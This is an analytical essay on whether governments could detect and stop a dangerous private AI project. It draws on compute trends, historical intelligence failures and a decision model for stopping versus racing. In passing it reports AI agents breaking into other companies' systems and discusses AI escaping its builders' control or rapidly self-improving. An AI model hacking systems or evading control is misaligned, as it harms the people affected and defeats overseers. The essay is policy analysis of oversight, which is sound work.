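The first rate comes from a 2024 paper led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, which covered models from 2012 to 2023 and only the first stage of their training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) produced the second. It combined results from 38 tests into one capability score, C, and related it to training compute, F, by the equation C = k log F + b, where k is how much capability rises with extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Among frontier models, k was about 0.168 and b rose by about 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed score fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

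The third rate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the later name of the Singularity Institute that Hibbard criticised. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher picked out the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached each level of capability with the least compute so far, and fitted a line for each level. On the median line, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year. The 60-fold figure in the title is a weighted average, based on his own judgement of which levels deserved more weight.

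All three rates are very uncertain. Ho and colleagues could estimate k from only three families of Meta's Llama models, and their results ranged from no improvement, in which case the gap never closes, to 50-fold a year, which would close it in 1.8 years. Scher's forecast for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. The gap would close in 10 years at the low end of that interval and 1.3 years at the high end. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay that reviews these estimates, gives a best guess of 10-fold and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy".

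A small group may also benefit less than these rates suggest. The Epoch AI essay argues that some improvements save more in larger training runs. In one experiment, replacing an older design with the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and by a factor of 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If the largest savings appear only in very large training runs, a group with 30 chips will not get them. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so nobody knows whether the pattern holds at frontier scale.

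Other savings depend on someone else's large model. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a bigger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Distillation helps a group catch up with what others have built, but not go beyond it. A group can also download an openly released model and improve it. The essay cites an estimate that individual techniques for improving a finished model are usually worth a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute. A group that found two such techniques, each worth a factor of 30, could cover most of a 1,000-fold gap if the effects multiplied, which they may not.

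The example also omits the other developers. If better methods spread to everyone, a company that already has 1,000 times the small group's compute can reach the capability now, and the small group follows 3.9 years later at the middle rate. The government would then have almost four years to observe the capability at a conspicuous company before the obscure group had it. Officials who paid attention would know what to look for, although by then they might have to look in many places. A small group can surprise the government only if it reaches the capability first, which requires an idea that the large companies lack or have ignored.

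### Many small sites

A group might also spread its training over many buildings, each too small to stand out. Companies already have a reason to try this, because supplying several gigawatts in one place is hard. But Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that the chips have to exchange updates several times a second, and distance slows the exchange.

Dividing a project among many sites makes each one harder to notice, but it also gives a government more sites to find. A project that needed 100,000 H100-equivalents could put 1,000 in each of 100 buildings. If each building independently had a 99% chance of staying hidden, the chance that all 100 stayed hidden would be about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰). The project would also have to buy the chips and staff the buildings. Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), therefore expect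 whistleblower programmes and records of who holds each chip to work even against a project divided among fairly small clusters. The records would be useless if training worked well on thousands of home computers, because nobody tracks those.

### The brain in a box

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes defends a scenario in which a government would have almost nothing to detect. A small team using very little compute builds a system that goes from "unimpressive" to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months. Byrnes says this scenario, known as "brain in a box in a basement", was common in discussions a decade or two ago, and that Eliezer Yudkowsky was its best-known advocate.

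Byrnes doesn't expect today's language models to behave this way. He thinks a different kind of AI, closer to how the human brain learns, will eventually replace them. Human brains run on about 20 watts and learn from far less text than a language model, so he concludes that there must be an undiscovered method that gets much more intelligence out of much less computing. Once researchers find it, he thinks they may need little further work to turn it from a curiosity into a superintelligence.

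One objection is that somebody would already have found such a method if it existed and were worth trillions of dollars. Byrnes concedes that hugely profitable inventions rarely arrive many years later than they could have, but he cites exceptions such as wheels on suitcases. However, AI has attracted thousands of well-paid researchers, which wheeled suitcases never did.

The evidence from existing AI is mixed, but some of it supports Byrnes. A 2025 analysis that Scher cites found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. A few people in a rented office could do such work with a cluster of that size, which Scher calls "effectively undetectable".

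The other half of the evidence favours large companies. People who work on frontier models report that many ideas look good in small experiments and fail in large ones, so a team needs a lot of compute to learn which of its ideas work at scale. A University of Chicago group reviewed past advances, ran small tests of its own, and found that the largest advances needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. On this view, a small team might have the right idea but could not confirm it without hardware that others would notice.

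All this evidence comes from neural networks roughly like today's, and Byrnes is predicting a different kind of AI, so the Chicago findings make his scenario less likely but don't refute it. If he is right, monitoring electricity use and chips won't help, and the state has to rely on what the team's members say and publish. Even an agency that knew every member might see no reason to act, because the system would look unimpressive until shortly before it became overwhelmingly powerful.

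### Aum Shinrikyo

Police have missed a dangerous private project before, even though it was much easier to detect than a few racks of computers. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement led by Shoko Asahara, recruited trained scientists and tried to make biological and chemical weapons in the early 1990s. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues reconstructed the programme in *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), partly from interviews with imprisoned members.

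The authorities had early reasons to suspect Aum. In November 1989 members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who was preparing a case against the movement, along with his wife and baby son. One of Aum's badges was in the family's flat, but the police did not follow the lead far. In the summer of 1993 people living near Aum's building in Tokyo complained of a foul smell, and local officials took a sample of liquid from its outside wall. Scientists did not discover until years later that the liquid contained anthrax bacteria, which were of a harmless vaccine strain.

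Aum's chemists made their first sarin, a nerve agent, in late 1993, and the movement built a factory near Mount Fuji to produce it by the tonne. On 27 June 1994 members released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing seven people. The police identified the poison within about a week. They suspected a local resident, Yoshiyuki Kono, because he kept chemicals at home, although he had raised the alarm and his wife was gravely ill from the gas.

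That July, people near the factory reported fumes. Police traced chemical purchases to companies linked to Aum, and in November a police laboratory found sarin residues in soil from beside the site. A national newspaper, the *Yomiuri Shimbun*, reported the finding on 1 January 1995, and Aum hurried to disguise the factory. After Aum members abducted a man in Tokyo, the police prepared large raids for 22 March. Aum learned that raids were coming. On 20 March its members released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

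The police knew of a link between Aum and sarin about four months before the subway attack, but several things held them back. The law protected religious organisations, and the memory of religious persecution before 1945 made officials reluctant to investigate them. Each prefecture had its own police force, so different investigators handled the murder, the Matsumoto attack and the factory. Making sarin was not yet a crime in Japan; parliament banned it the month after the subway attack. American intelligence officials later told the US Senate that they had not been watching Aum, although the group's members had shopped for equipment in the United States.

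The comparison with Aum suggests that a small AI group could go unnoticed for longer. Aum had thousands of followers, poisoned its neighbours and committed murder, and its factory stank. A quiet software team would give the police none of these leads. Intelligence agencies have paid much more attention to private groups since the attacks of September 2001, which could make such a team easier to notice, but they look mainly for violence and known dangerous materials, and writing code and buying a few dozen chips involves neither.

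### What a known company has built

Governments already know about companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, but officials might not learn in time that a particular model was dangerous or decisive.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that a company might well train AGI and use it internally for some time before the public finds out. The company would have reason to keep it secret, because it could use the model for its own research and extend its lead, while an announcement would alert competitors and invite regulation. Kokotajlo's main worry is that very few people could then check whether the system was safe or object to how its owners used it.

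The methods that find data centres do little against this kind of secrecy. Fans and power lines show that a site is operating, but not which computations it is doing. In satellite images, a company training a superintelligence looks much like one answering customers' questions. Epoch AI also points out that a data centre can handle many jobs at once and need not be used for a single training run.

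Some progress also needs no new hardware. Frontier models have gained about 0.55 points a year on a scale devised by Ho and colleagues, who estimate that better algorithms and data would still add about 0.3 points a year if training compute stopped growing, though the figure could be from 0.1 to 0.5. More than half of a typical year's progress could therefore happen without any change visible from outside the developer's buildings.

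Public test results are a better guide, but only for models that outsiders can use. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could detect a doubling in the pace of AI progress within two or three months, but their method raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations in which nothing had changed. An unreleased model has no public scores, so a sudden jump in capability inside one company would not appear in their data.

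The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested new models before their public release, which is the kind of access that the June 2026 executive order requests. But companies cooperate voluntarily, and the testing is scheduled around a planned release. A model that a company uses only for its own research has no release date, so the company could use it for months without triggering a test.

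Scher lists stronger measures for enforcing a ban on AI research, including placing full-time government auditors inside the companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done with inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An auditor on site can ask what a training run is for. Without such auditors, governments learn about internal models mostly from the company, from employees who talk, or from spies.

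A company may be slow to tell a government what it knows. In 2026 OpenAI learned of a breach of an Australian portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and told the Australian government only weeks later, even though the breach concerned the government's own services and OpenAI was very well known. A delay of weeks may be tolerable for a health portal, but if a model improves very quickly, as in Byrnes's scenario, it could use up all the time the government has to respond.

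A leak would often cut the delay short. Thousands of people work at the frontier companies, many hold strong views about AI risk, and some have already resigned publicly over it. Secrecy is easier to keep if only a few dozen employees know about the model, but then the company gets less use out of it. A large company therefore seems unlikely to hide something as important as AGI for long, though hiding it for a few months seems quite possible.

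## Would officials understand it and act fast enough?

A government that has received a warning still has to work out what it means, choose a response and get somebody to carry it out. Bureaucratic inertia, the tendency of large organisations to stick to their routines and respond late to anything outside them, can delay any of these steps. Much of what scholars know about this comes from surprise attacks, because they can check the files afterwards to see who knew what and when.

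### How a warning gets lost

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter studied the warnings that preceded the Japanese attack of December 1941 in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). American codebreakers had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages for more than a year. That October they decoded one in which Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide the harbour into areas and report which ships lay in each. In hindsight the message looks like preparation for an air raid, but at the time it was one of a great many, and Tokyo was asking about ships in other ports too. Wohlstetter called evidence of the coming event "signals" and the irrelevant or misleading evidence around it "noise". She concluded that the Americans had plenty of signals but far too much noise to pick them out.

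Officials who follow AI also have trouble telling important news from noise. Companies that say they are building AGI compete for attention with others that promise to settle Mars, replace national currencies or make fusion power cheap, which gives officials one more reason to treat talk of AGI as marketing. AI news also regularly raises smaller worries, such as faked videos and lost jobs. A report that a company's internal model had started to improve itself would reach officials among these other claims and worries.

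Even when somebody recognises a warning, agencies may still fail to pass it on or act on it. The 9/11 Commission's 2004 report found several such failures before the attacks of September 2001. In January 2000 the CIA tracked two al-Qaeda members to a meeting in Malaysia. It knew that one had an American visa, and by March it had learned that the other had flown to Los Angeles. Nobody put either man on a watchlist until late August 2001, and the FBI was still looking for them when they helped to hijack one of the planes. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix suggested that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flying schools, but no manager at FBI headquarters saw his memo before the attacks. The Commission concluded that some agencies watched for threats abroad and others for threats from people settled in the United States, but none looked for foreign threats to targets inside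 the country.

A dangerous AI project at an American company could fall into a similar gap. Intelligence agencies mostly look abroad, the FBI looks for crimes, and the Commerce Department's testers look at models that companies offer them. A company that trains a model for its own research may give none of them a reason to act.

Officials also tend to wait for proof, which is usually sensible because most alarms are false. On the morning of the Pearl Harbor attack, two radar operators in Hawaii reported a large group of aircraft approaching. The officer who took the call told them not to worry, because he knew that American bombers were due from California. His guess was reasonable, and he had no better evidence until the attack began. With AI, the most convincing evidence that a system could overpower a state might come too late for the state to do much about it.

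Even when officials agree that there is a problem, several agencies may have to agree on what to do. The political scientist Graham Allison studied this in *Essence of Decision* (1971), his book about the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. People usually explain a government's actions as if one person had chosen them for a reason. Allison added two models to this one. In his organisational model, a government is a loose collection of organisations that follow standard procedures, so what it does depends largely on what they already know how to do. In his model of bureaucratic politics, government action results from bargaining between officials who see the problem differently because they hold different jobs, and the outcome may be one that none of them wanted.

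On 4 October 1962 American officials discussed sending a U-2 spy plane over western Cuba, where they suspected the Soviet Union was installing missiles. The plane did not take its photographs until 14 October. For part of that time the CIA and the Air Force argued about whose pilots should fly, while the State Department pressed for less risky alternatives. The photographs showed missile sites under construction. President Kennedy learned of them on 16 October and announced a naval blockade on 22 October. His advisers disagreed about how to respond, but he could settle the argument, and the government chose its response in six days, four fewer than it had taken to get the photographs.

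Allison's organisational model allows for fast government action. An agency with a suitable routine can act within days, and in June 2026 an official order came three days after the launch of an AI model. Governments can also set up a team outside the normal routines. *On the referendum #31*, a blog post by the British political adviser Dominic Cummings, discusses Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that was meant to put AI to military use within six months of receiving funding. Cummings argues that the technology itself is not what limits governments' use of new technologies. But Maven's staff had a clear task and their superiors' support, both of which officials would lack if they proposed to stop a famous company.

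Incentives can also slow officials down. Suppose that raising a false alarm would do harm F to an official's reputation or career, and that failing to act on a real danger would do harm M. An official who considers only these harms will act when the probability of danger, p, satisfies pM > (1 − p)F, or p > F / (F + M). If a missed danger would harm the country 99 times as much as a false alarm, the country should want its officials to act once p passes 1%. But an official shares the blame for a missed danger with everyone else who missed it, and often bears the blame for a false alarm alone. An official for whom F and M are equal will wait until p passes 50%.

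In 1976 the American government acted within weeks on very thin evidence of a coming pandemic, which counts against the view that it always waits for proof. That February a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of swine flu, and experts feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. In March President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. More than 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when officials suspended the programme because some recipients had developed a paralysing illness, Guillain–Barré syndrome. The pandemic never came. A few weeks after the suspension, David Sencer, who had pushed for the programme as head of the Centers for Disease Control, lost his job. His successors would have known this, and it may have made them more reluctant to act on similar evidence.

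### "Too stupid" to notice?

Long before most governments took much interest in AI, writers on the subject were arguing about whether governments would understand it. In June 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether the first group to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would soon control a much larger share of the world than the first farmers or industrialists had.

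An audience member asked whether a powerful body such as a government might develop the technology and keep it secret. Yudkowsky answered that, as far as he could tell, "what happens when the government tries to develop AI is nothing". He thought progress depended on finding bright researchers and leaving them alone, but that people who approve grants want a report in two years justifying their decision. He said he was "not very afraid of the government". Hanson agreed that governments too often try to grab a technology before there is anything to grab. He thought secrecy made sense in a total war, for a technology with a strong and immediate military use, but that a country usually gains more by sharing.

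Both men were discussing whether a government could build advanced AI itself. A government that could not might still notice that someone else was succeeding.

The harsher claim comes from *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, a LessWrong discussion of the debate. A commenter there said Hanson had separately argued that governments are "too stupid to notice early brain emulation or AI technology" and to see that it is about to transform the world. (Brain emulation means running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer.) The wording is the commenter's, so it is weak evidence of how strongly Hanson held the view.

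In another comment, someone asked whether this could be true even of the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, and IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence, since noticing such things is their job. The reply, mostly about secrecy, was that even if governments could not keep AI to themselves for long, a four-year lead, like the one between the first American and Soviet nuclear tests, would be a very long time during an intelligence explosion. The person who had asked about the agencies then wrote that several government departments specialise in this sort of thing and "no doubt already understand". In that commenter's view, what matters is whether their message gets through, whether military commanders take their own scientists seriously, and whether they then get approval from the top.

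For a government to act, specialists have to understand the situation, their message has to reach the commanders, the commanders have to believe it, and political leaders have to approve a response. As with the five conditions for suppression, each step can be likely while the whole chain is unlikely. A government can therefore fail to act even when one of its agencies is full of experts.

Pearl Harbor and the September 11 attacks mostly support the argument in the agencies' defense. The codebreakers in 1941 were good at their work, and the FBI agent in Phoenix had the right idea in 2001. On 6 August 2001, the CIA told President Bush in his daily briefing that bin Laden was determined to strike inside the United States, though it could not say where, when or how.

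Outsiders may also underrate the specialists. *Assessment of intelligence agency functionality is difficult yet important* argues that many people conclude an intelligence agency is harmless because its weak and corrupt parts are easier to see than its hardened ones. This is a fair reason not to dismiss the agencies, but the same secrecy makes it hard to confirm that anyone inside them understands AI.

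### COVID-19 and the atomic bomb

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner cites COVID-19 as an example of how suddenly a state can act. In late February and early March 2020, the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP, which hardly anyone would have thought politically possible in January.

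The same weeks also show how much a problem can grow during a delay. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January, and the United States declared a national emergency six weeks later, on 13 March. Officials had the warning and could have calculated that, over six weeks, infections would multiply by 128 if they doubled every six days, or by more than 16,000 if they doubled every three days.

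Some governments were much faster. Taiwan began inspecting passengers on flights from Wuhan on 31 December 2019, the day China's first reports reached the World Health Organization. It had suffered badly from SARS, a related disease, in 2003, and had then set up a command centre for epidemics. No government has yet had an AI disaster on the scale of SARS to learn from.

Aschenbrenner thinks the stock market crash made many people take COVID-19 seriously, and he expects enormous AI companies and an AI mania to do the same for AGI. A boom would show officials that AI is important, but unlike the crash, it would also be a sign that things are going well, which may make them less willing to interfere.

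A late response to a virus can still save lives by preventing further infections. A late response to an AI might achieve much less if the AI had already spread to computers its builders did not control, or had already given its owner the power to resist.

The atomic bomb project started slowly. Leo Szilard, the physicist who drafted Einstein's letter of August 1939, also urged other scientists to keep their results secret, and they mocked him for it. According to Aschenbrenner, opinion changed as experimental results came in, and the government acted once most of the scientists believed a bomb was close. Szilard thought the authorities' sluggishness had delayed the project by at least a year. The last column of the table shows how much the length of tasks AI can do would grow over the same delay if it doubled every four months.

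| Event | Months after the letter | Growth in AI task length |
|---|---|---|
| Roosevelt receives the letter; a committee forms (October 1939) | 2 | 1.4-fold |
| The British government concludes that a bomb is inevitable (March 1941) | 19 | 27-fold |
| The United States launches a full-scale effort (December 1941) | 28 | 128-fold |
| The Army sets up the Manhattan Engineer District (August 1942) | 36 | 512-fold |

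The first test took place in July 1945, just under three years after the Army set up the district. The government had already spent about that long getting organised.

This doesn't prove that a government would need three years to stop an AI project. Some of the delay had good scientific reasons. Until two physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, did a new calculation in early 1940, many experts thought a bomb would need tonnes of uranium and be too heavy for an aircraft. The government also had to create an industry, whereas stopping a company might take only an order and some police officers. And the delay turned out not to matter much, because Germany's programme was even slower. The years before December 1941 are the most relevant part of this history, since officials spent most of them failing to decide.

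### The arithmetic of delay

If the length of task that AI can do doubles every four months, it will double nine times during a three-year government response, growing by a factor of 512. An AI that could do tasks that take a person one hour when officials received the warning could, by the time they acted, do tasks that take 512 hours, or about three months of full-time work.

The four-month figure rests on work by METR, an American non-profit that measures AI capabilities. METR estimates how long skilled people need for a set of tasks, most of them in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) it found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, but only about every seven months over the whole period since 2019. Later estimates from Britain's AI Security Institute and from Anthropic came to about four months.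 The choice makes an enormous difference over three years:

| Length of the delay | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2-fold | 1.7-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 1 year | 16-fold | 8-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 3 years | 4,096-fold | 512-fold | 35-fold |

These numbers have serious limits. METR considers its own measurements unreliable above 16 hours, and the best models had already reached that length by the spring of 2026, so nobody can measure the next doublings well. A model that succeeds half the time may be useless for work where failure has serious consequences. METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work. Above all, task length doesn't measure power, so an AI that could do three months of programming might or might not be able to threaten a state.

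A government's chances depend less on the total growth than on how much time passes between the evidence convincing officials and it becoming too late to act. Suppose officials are convinced once AI can do tasks of length C, and it is too late once AI can do tasks of length L. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every d months, officials have d × log₂(L/C) months to act. For example, if a week's work (40 hours) convinces them and a year's work (2,000 hours) is too late, L/C is 50 and log₂(50) is about 5.6. With a doubling time of four months, they have about 23 months, which is enough for a government that needs six months but not for one that needs three years. Both thresholds are guesses, but the formula shows that being convinced earlier can help officials as well as acting faster. If a day's work (8 hours) were enough to convince them, they would have about 32 months.

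They would have less time if AI sped up AI research, because d would then shrink during the delay. Yudkowsky expects such a speedup. In an essay in the same book as the debate, he argues that an AI could improve itself so fast by human standards that strategies relying on people to react are unlikely to work in the long run. He also notes that a mind running a million times as fast as a human one would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. It would do about 19,000 years of thinking in a week that officials spent arranging a meeting. He said that physics allows this speed, but did not predict that the first such AI would reach it. At the debate he said that the first computer copy of a brain might run a thousand times faster than a person or a thousand times slower.

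If AI improves over years, as the METR trend suggests, an ordinary government might respond in time after a clear early warning. If it improves over weeks, as in Byrnes's scenario of a brain in a box, officials could act in time only if they had already decided what to do, for example through a law that automatically stops training after a certain test result.

### What officials understood in 2025 and 2026

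In *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (Beall, 2025), Mark Beall, who had worked in the Pentagon, told an audience of technologists and policymakers that many people in Washington were unaware that AGI might come soon, or discounted the possibility. He blamed some of the ignorance on people who worried about AGI. He said many of them had thought it dangerous to discuss the subject with officials, because the government might join the race and make it worse.

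Officials may also understand the stakes and still do nothing because they think it is too late to act. Beall says many of the members of Congress and current and former officials he talked to told him that nothing could stop the race.

Like the Commission, Beall blames a failure of imagination for the attacks of 2001, and he fears a similar failure with AI. He wants classified tests for dangerous capabilities and early warning of sudden jumps in what AI can do. He also asks technologists to take government jobs with authority, because he doesn't think advising is enough. This would put fewer people between the specialists and the decision. He estimated in May 2025 that the country had perhaps 1,000 days to act, and about half of them had passed by early October 2026. Beall was trying to persuade his listeners, so he may have exaggerated officials' ignorance and the urgency.

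Some elected politicians had clearly thought about the subject. At the same event Representative Bill Foster, a physicist, raised the possibility of exponential growth once AI started to improve itself, according to Beall. Sanders and Casar wrote the risk into a bill. Vice President J. D. Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety. Three months later he told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues in which companies build superintelligence within a few years. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if it had to, Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on.

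Governments have also hired people whose job is to understand frontier models. Britain set aside £100 million in 2023 for the body that became the AI Security Institute, which has since recruited more than 100 technical staff. Congress allotted up to $10 million to its American counterpart in 2024. Such bodies compete for staff with the companies whose models they test, which can usually pay far more. Even so, the claim that nobody in government could understand the technology is much weaker than it was in 2011.

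Leaders may hear warnings about AI and still dismiss them. President Trump has repeatedly called such warnings a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. After OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, Anthropic's chief executive called for developers to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX backed him. Trump attributed such concerns to "negative forces", even though the incidents were real and the warnings came from people who build the technology.

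Trump does think AI is important. When he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a coordinating body that reports directly to him, he described the technology as "bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and the Internet", which is roughly the definition of transformative AI. He accepts the scale of what the companies are building but rejects the claim that it is dangerous, so he has strong reason to want it finished.

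## Would a government rather stop the project or use it?

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) recounts a discussion with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They discussed whether the US military or another branch of the government might try to prevent the creation of AI at or above the human level because of the risk of an intelligence explosion. The consensus was that it would not, because prevention would only make it more likely that such AI "would first be created by a foreign power". Chalmers adds that, on this reasoning, an AI smarter than any human would be risky for the US government, but a Chinese one would be far riskier. He thought an arms race might follow once governments recognized the stakes.

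This evidence is weak. Cadets do not make policy, Chalmers does not say how many people took part, and the discussion was about AI in general rather than a private project. He also tells the story in a footnote to his own statement that it is "entirely possible" that people will actively prevent such AI by legal, financial or military means. The people at West Point accepted that the technology might be dangerous, but they expected the government to let it go ahead because it would be more dangerous in foreign hands. On this view, an official who fully understands the stakes may become less willing to stop a project.

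### The race argument in numbers

The West Point argument weighs the danger of a country's own AI against the danger of a rival's. A simple model needs four quantities, the first three measured on the same scale:

- D is the expected harm to the country from the home project, for example through accidents, misuse or loss of control.
- B is the project's expected benefit to the country, such as military strength and economic growth.
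- L is the country's loss if a rival builds the AI first.
- p is the probability that the rival does so once the government has stopped the home project.

If the government lets the project continue, the country can expect B − D. If the government stops it, the country avoids the harm and gives up the benefit, but loses L with probability p, so it can expect −pL. Stopping is therefore better only if

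pL < D − B

Suppose the project would do the country 30 units of harm (D) and 20 of good (B), and that a rival's success after the project was stopped would do 50 units of harm (L). Continuing then means a net loss of 10, while stopping means an expected loss of 50p, where p is the chance that the rival succeeds. Stopping is better only if p is below 0.2. A government that puts p at 0.5 would expect to lose 25 by stopping and 10 by continuing, so it would continue with a project that it expects to be harmful. If B is greater than D, stopping is never better, however small p is.

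The threshold for p is (D − B) / L, and it moves a great deal with officials' beliefs:

| What officials believe | D | B | L | Stopping is better if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The starting example | 30 | 20 | 50 | 0.2 |
| The AI is nearly harmless | 10 | 20 | 50 | (never better) |
| The home builder could easily lose control of it | 60 | 20 | 50 | 0.8 |
| Any builder could easily lose control of it | 60 | 20 | 80 | 0.5 |
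| The country could withstand a rival's AI | 30 | 20 | 25 | 0.4 |

Fear of losing control makes stopping the project more attractive, but how much depends on whose AI officials fear. Suppose new evidence adds 30 to D. If officials think only the home builder could lose control, the threshold rises to 0.8. If they think any builder could, they also see a rival's AI as more dangerous, because an AI that escapes from a Chinese laboratory might not stay in China. L then rises by 30 too, and the threshold rises only to 0.5.

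Adding the same amount x to both D and L gives a threshold of (10 + x) / (50 + x), which never reaches 1. So if a government is certain that its rival will build the AI, general fear of the technology is no reason to stop its own project. To justify stopping it, the government would have to believe that its own builder was considerably more dangerous than the rival. Officials might believe this about an obscure team with nobody working on safety, but would find it harder to believe about a leading American company.

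The last row of the table reflects a proposal from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that has long advised the American military. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) warns against an all-out race driven by the belief that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. It proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. The strategy does not aim to restrict AI, but a country that could ride out a rival's success would have less to lose by stopping a dangerous project of its own.

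Officials may never see an estimate of D. In *Snowdenizing UFAI*, a LessWrong discussion about whistle-blowers in government AI projects, commenters considered the Manhattan Project scientists who checked whether a nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere. One asked how high the probability would have had to be for the government to halt the project. Another guessed between 1 and 10%, but doubted that anyone would have given the project's military head a probability. This commenter imagined the scientists reporting a theoretical problem and the general replying that the Germans won't wait. This is only a guess about how people would have behaved, but a race could plausibly keep officials' own estimates of D low in this way.

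### A ban that binds the rival too

An international ban works on p. If the rival has to stop as well, the home government gives up much less by stopping.

Suppose two governments both have the values in the starting example. Each gets 0 if neither builds the AI, −10 if it builds the AI itself, and −50 if the other builds it first. Each will hold back only if it thinks the chance that the other is building is below 0.2. If each is 90% sure that the other is holding back, neither builds, but if each is only 70% sure, both build, even though both would prefer that nobody did. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Inspections can solve the problem because neither government wants to build if it knows the other isn't building.

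A ban is harder to keep if each government thinks it would gain by building the AI while the other complied. The agreement would then need penalties as well as inspections. Inspectors would have to find hidden data centres, which is hard when the sites are small.

Distrust between Washington and Beijing keeps p high. When Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for developers to slow down in September 2026, he insisted that an American slowdown must not last longer than the country's lead over China, according to *ترامب يرفض فرملة الذكاء الاصطناعي.. والصين في قلب السباق*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. He also wanted to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and to protect American models from theft. These conditions would keep p low while the companies worked on reducing D.

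In China the same conditions looked hostile. Al Bayan reports that the state-backed newspaper Global Times described Amodei's proposals as Cold War thinking, while the Chinese foreign ministry called for international cooperation on AI risks. Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026) reported Chinese experts' view that Americans on both sides of the debate over slowing AI want to contain China. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, so the article is better evidence of the official line than of what Chinese officials privately think. There is some common ground, however. According to a Reuters investigation cited by Al Bayan, Chinese safety frameworks have since 2024 covered the possibility that an advanced system might expand its own resources and escape human control.

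A working ban would require each government to stop its own companies and any small group it found. Governments would therefore be much more likely to stop a private project, even if they would rather use the technology.

### Seizing the project, and other gaps in the model

The inequality compares only stopping the project with leaving it alone, but a government can also seize it. Suppose that state control reduces D from 30 to 22, because soldiers guard the building and officials supervise the work, and reduces B from 20 to 16, because some researchers leave. The country can then expect −6, compared with −10 if the government leaves the project in private hands. Stopping beats seizing only if 50p is less than 6, or p is below 0.12. The option of seizing the project therefore makes stopping it less attractive, even though the AI itself is just as dangerous. Steering can have the same effect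 if it makes the project safer without reducing B much.

The model also assumes that the rival cannot win while the home project continues. If the rival has a probability r of building the AI first even then, stopping is better when

(p − r)L < (1 − r)(D − B)

In the starting example, suppose the rival's chance is 0.2 if the home project continues and 0.3 if it stops. The left side is 5 and the right side is 8, so the government should stop the project, even though p is above the old threshold of 0.2. The decision depends mainly on how much stopping the project would help the rival.

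For this reason, the race argument protects a leading frontier company much better than it protects a small private group. Closing the country's best AI company may greatly improve a rival's chances, but closing a team of thirty people gives the rival almost nothing, because the frontier companies carry on. The exception is a team that has found a method nobody else knows. Officials who understood this would have good reason to want the method, so they would probably seize the project rather than stop it.

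Another simplification is to treat the government as one decision-maker who adds up the country's gains and losses. In practice, a general may value a weapon more than a health official does, and a president may care more about the next election than about p.

### What American officials said in the autumn of 2026

President Trump has rejected calls to slow AI development. One of his remarks came two days after Amodei and other company heads called for a slower pace (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). According to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, he told reporters, "Whoever wins AI, wins," and said that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way. Al Bayan reports that he also wrote that there was a malicious conspiracy against AI and data centres, and that only China would benefit from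 it.

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, spoke in similar terms after Trump chose him in October to lead the new Super Intelligence Force. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026). The force's stated aims include keeping America ahead of the world in AI. Clayton is therefore responsible for maintaining that lead, and he also oversees the agencies that Seth Herd and others expect to recognise a dangerous AI project first.

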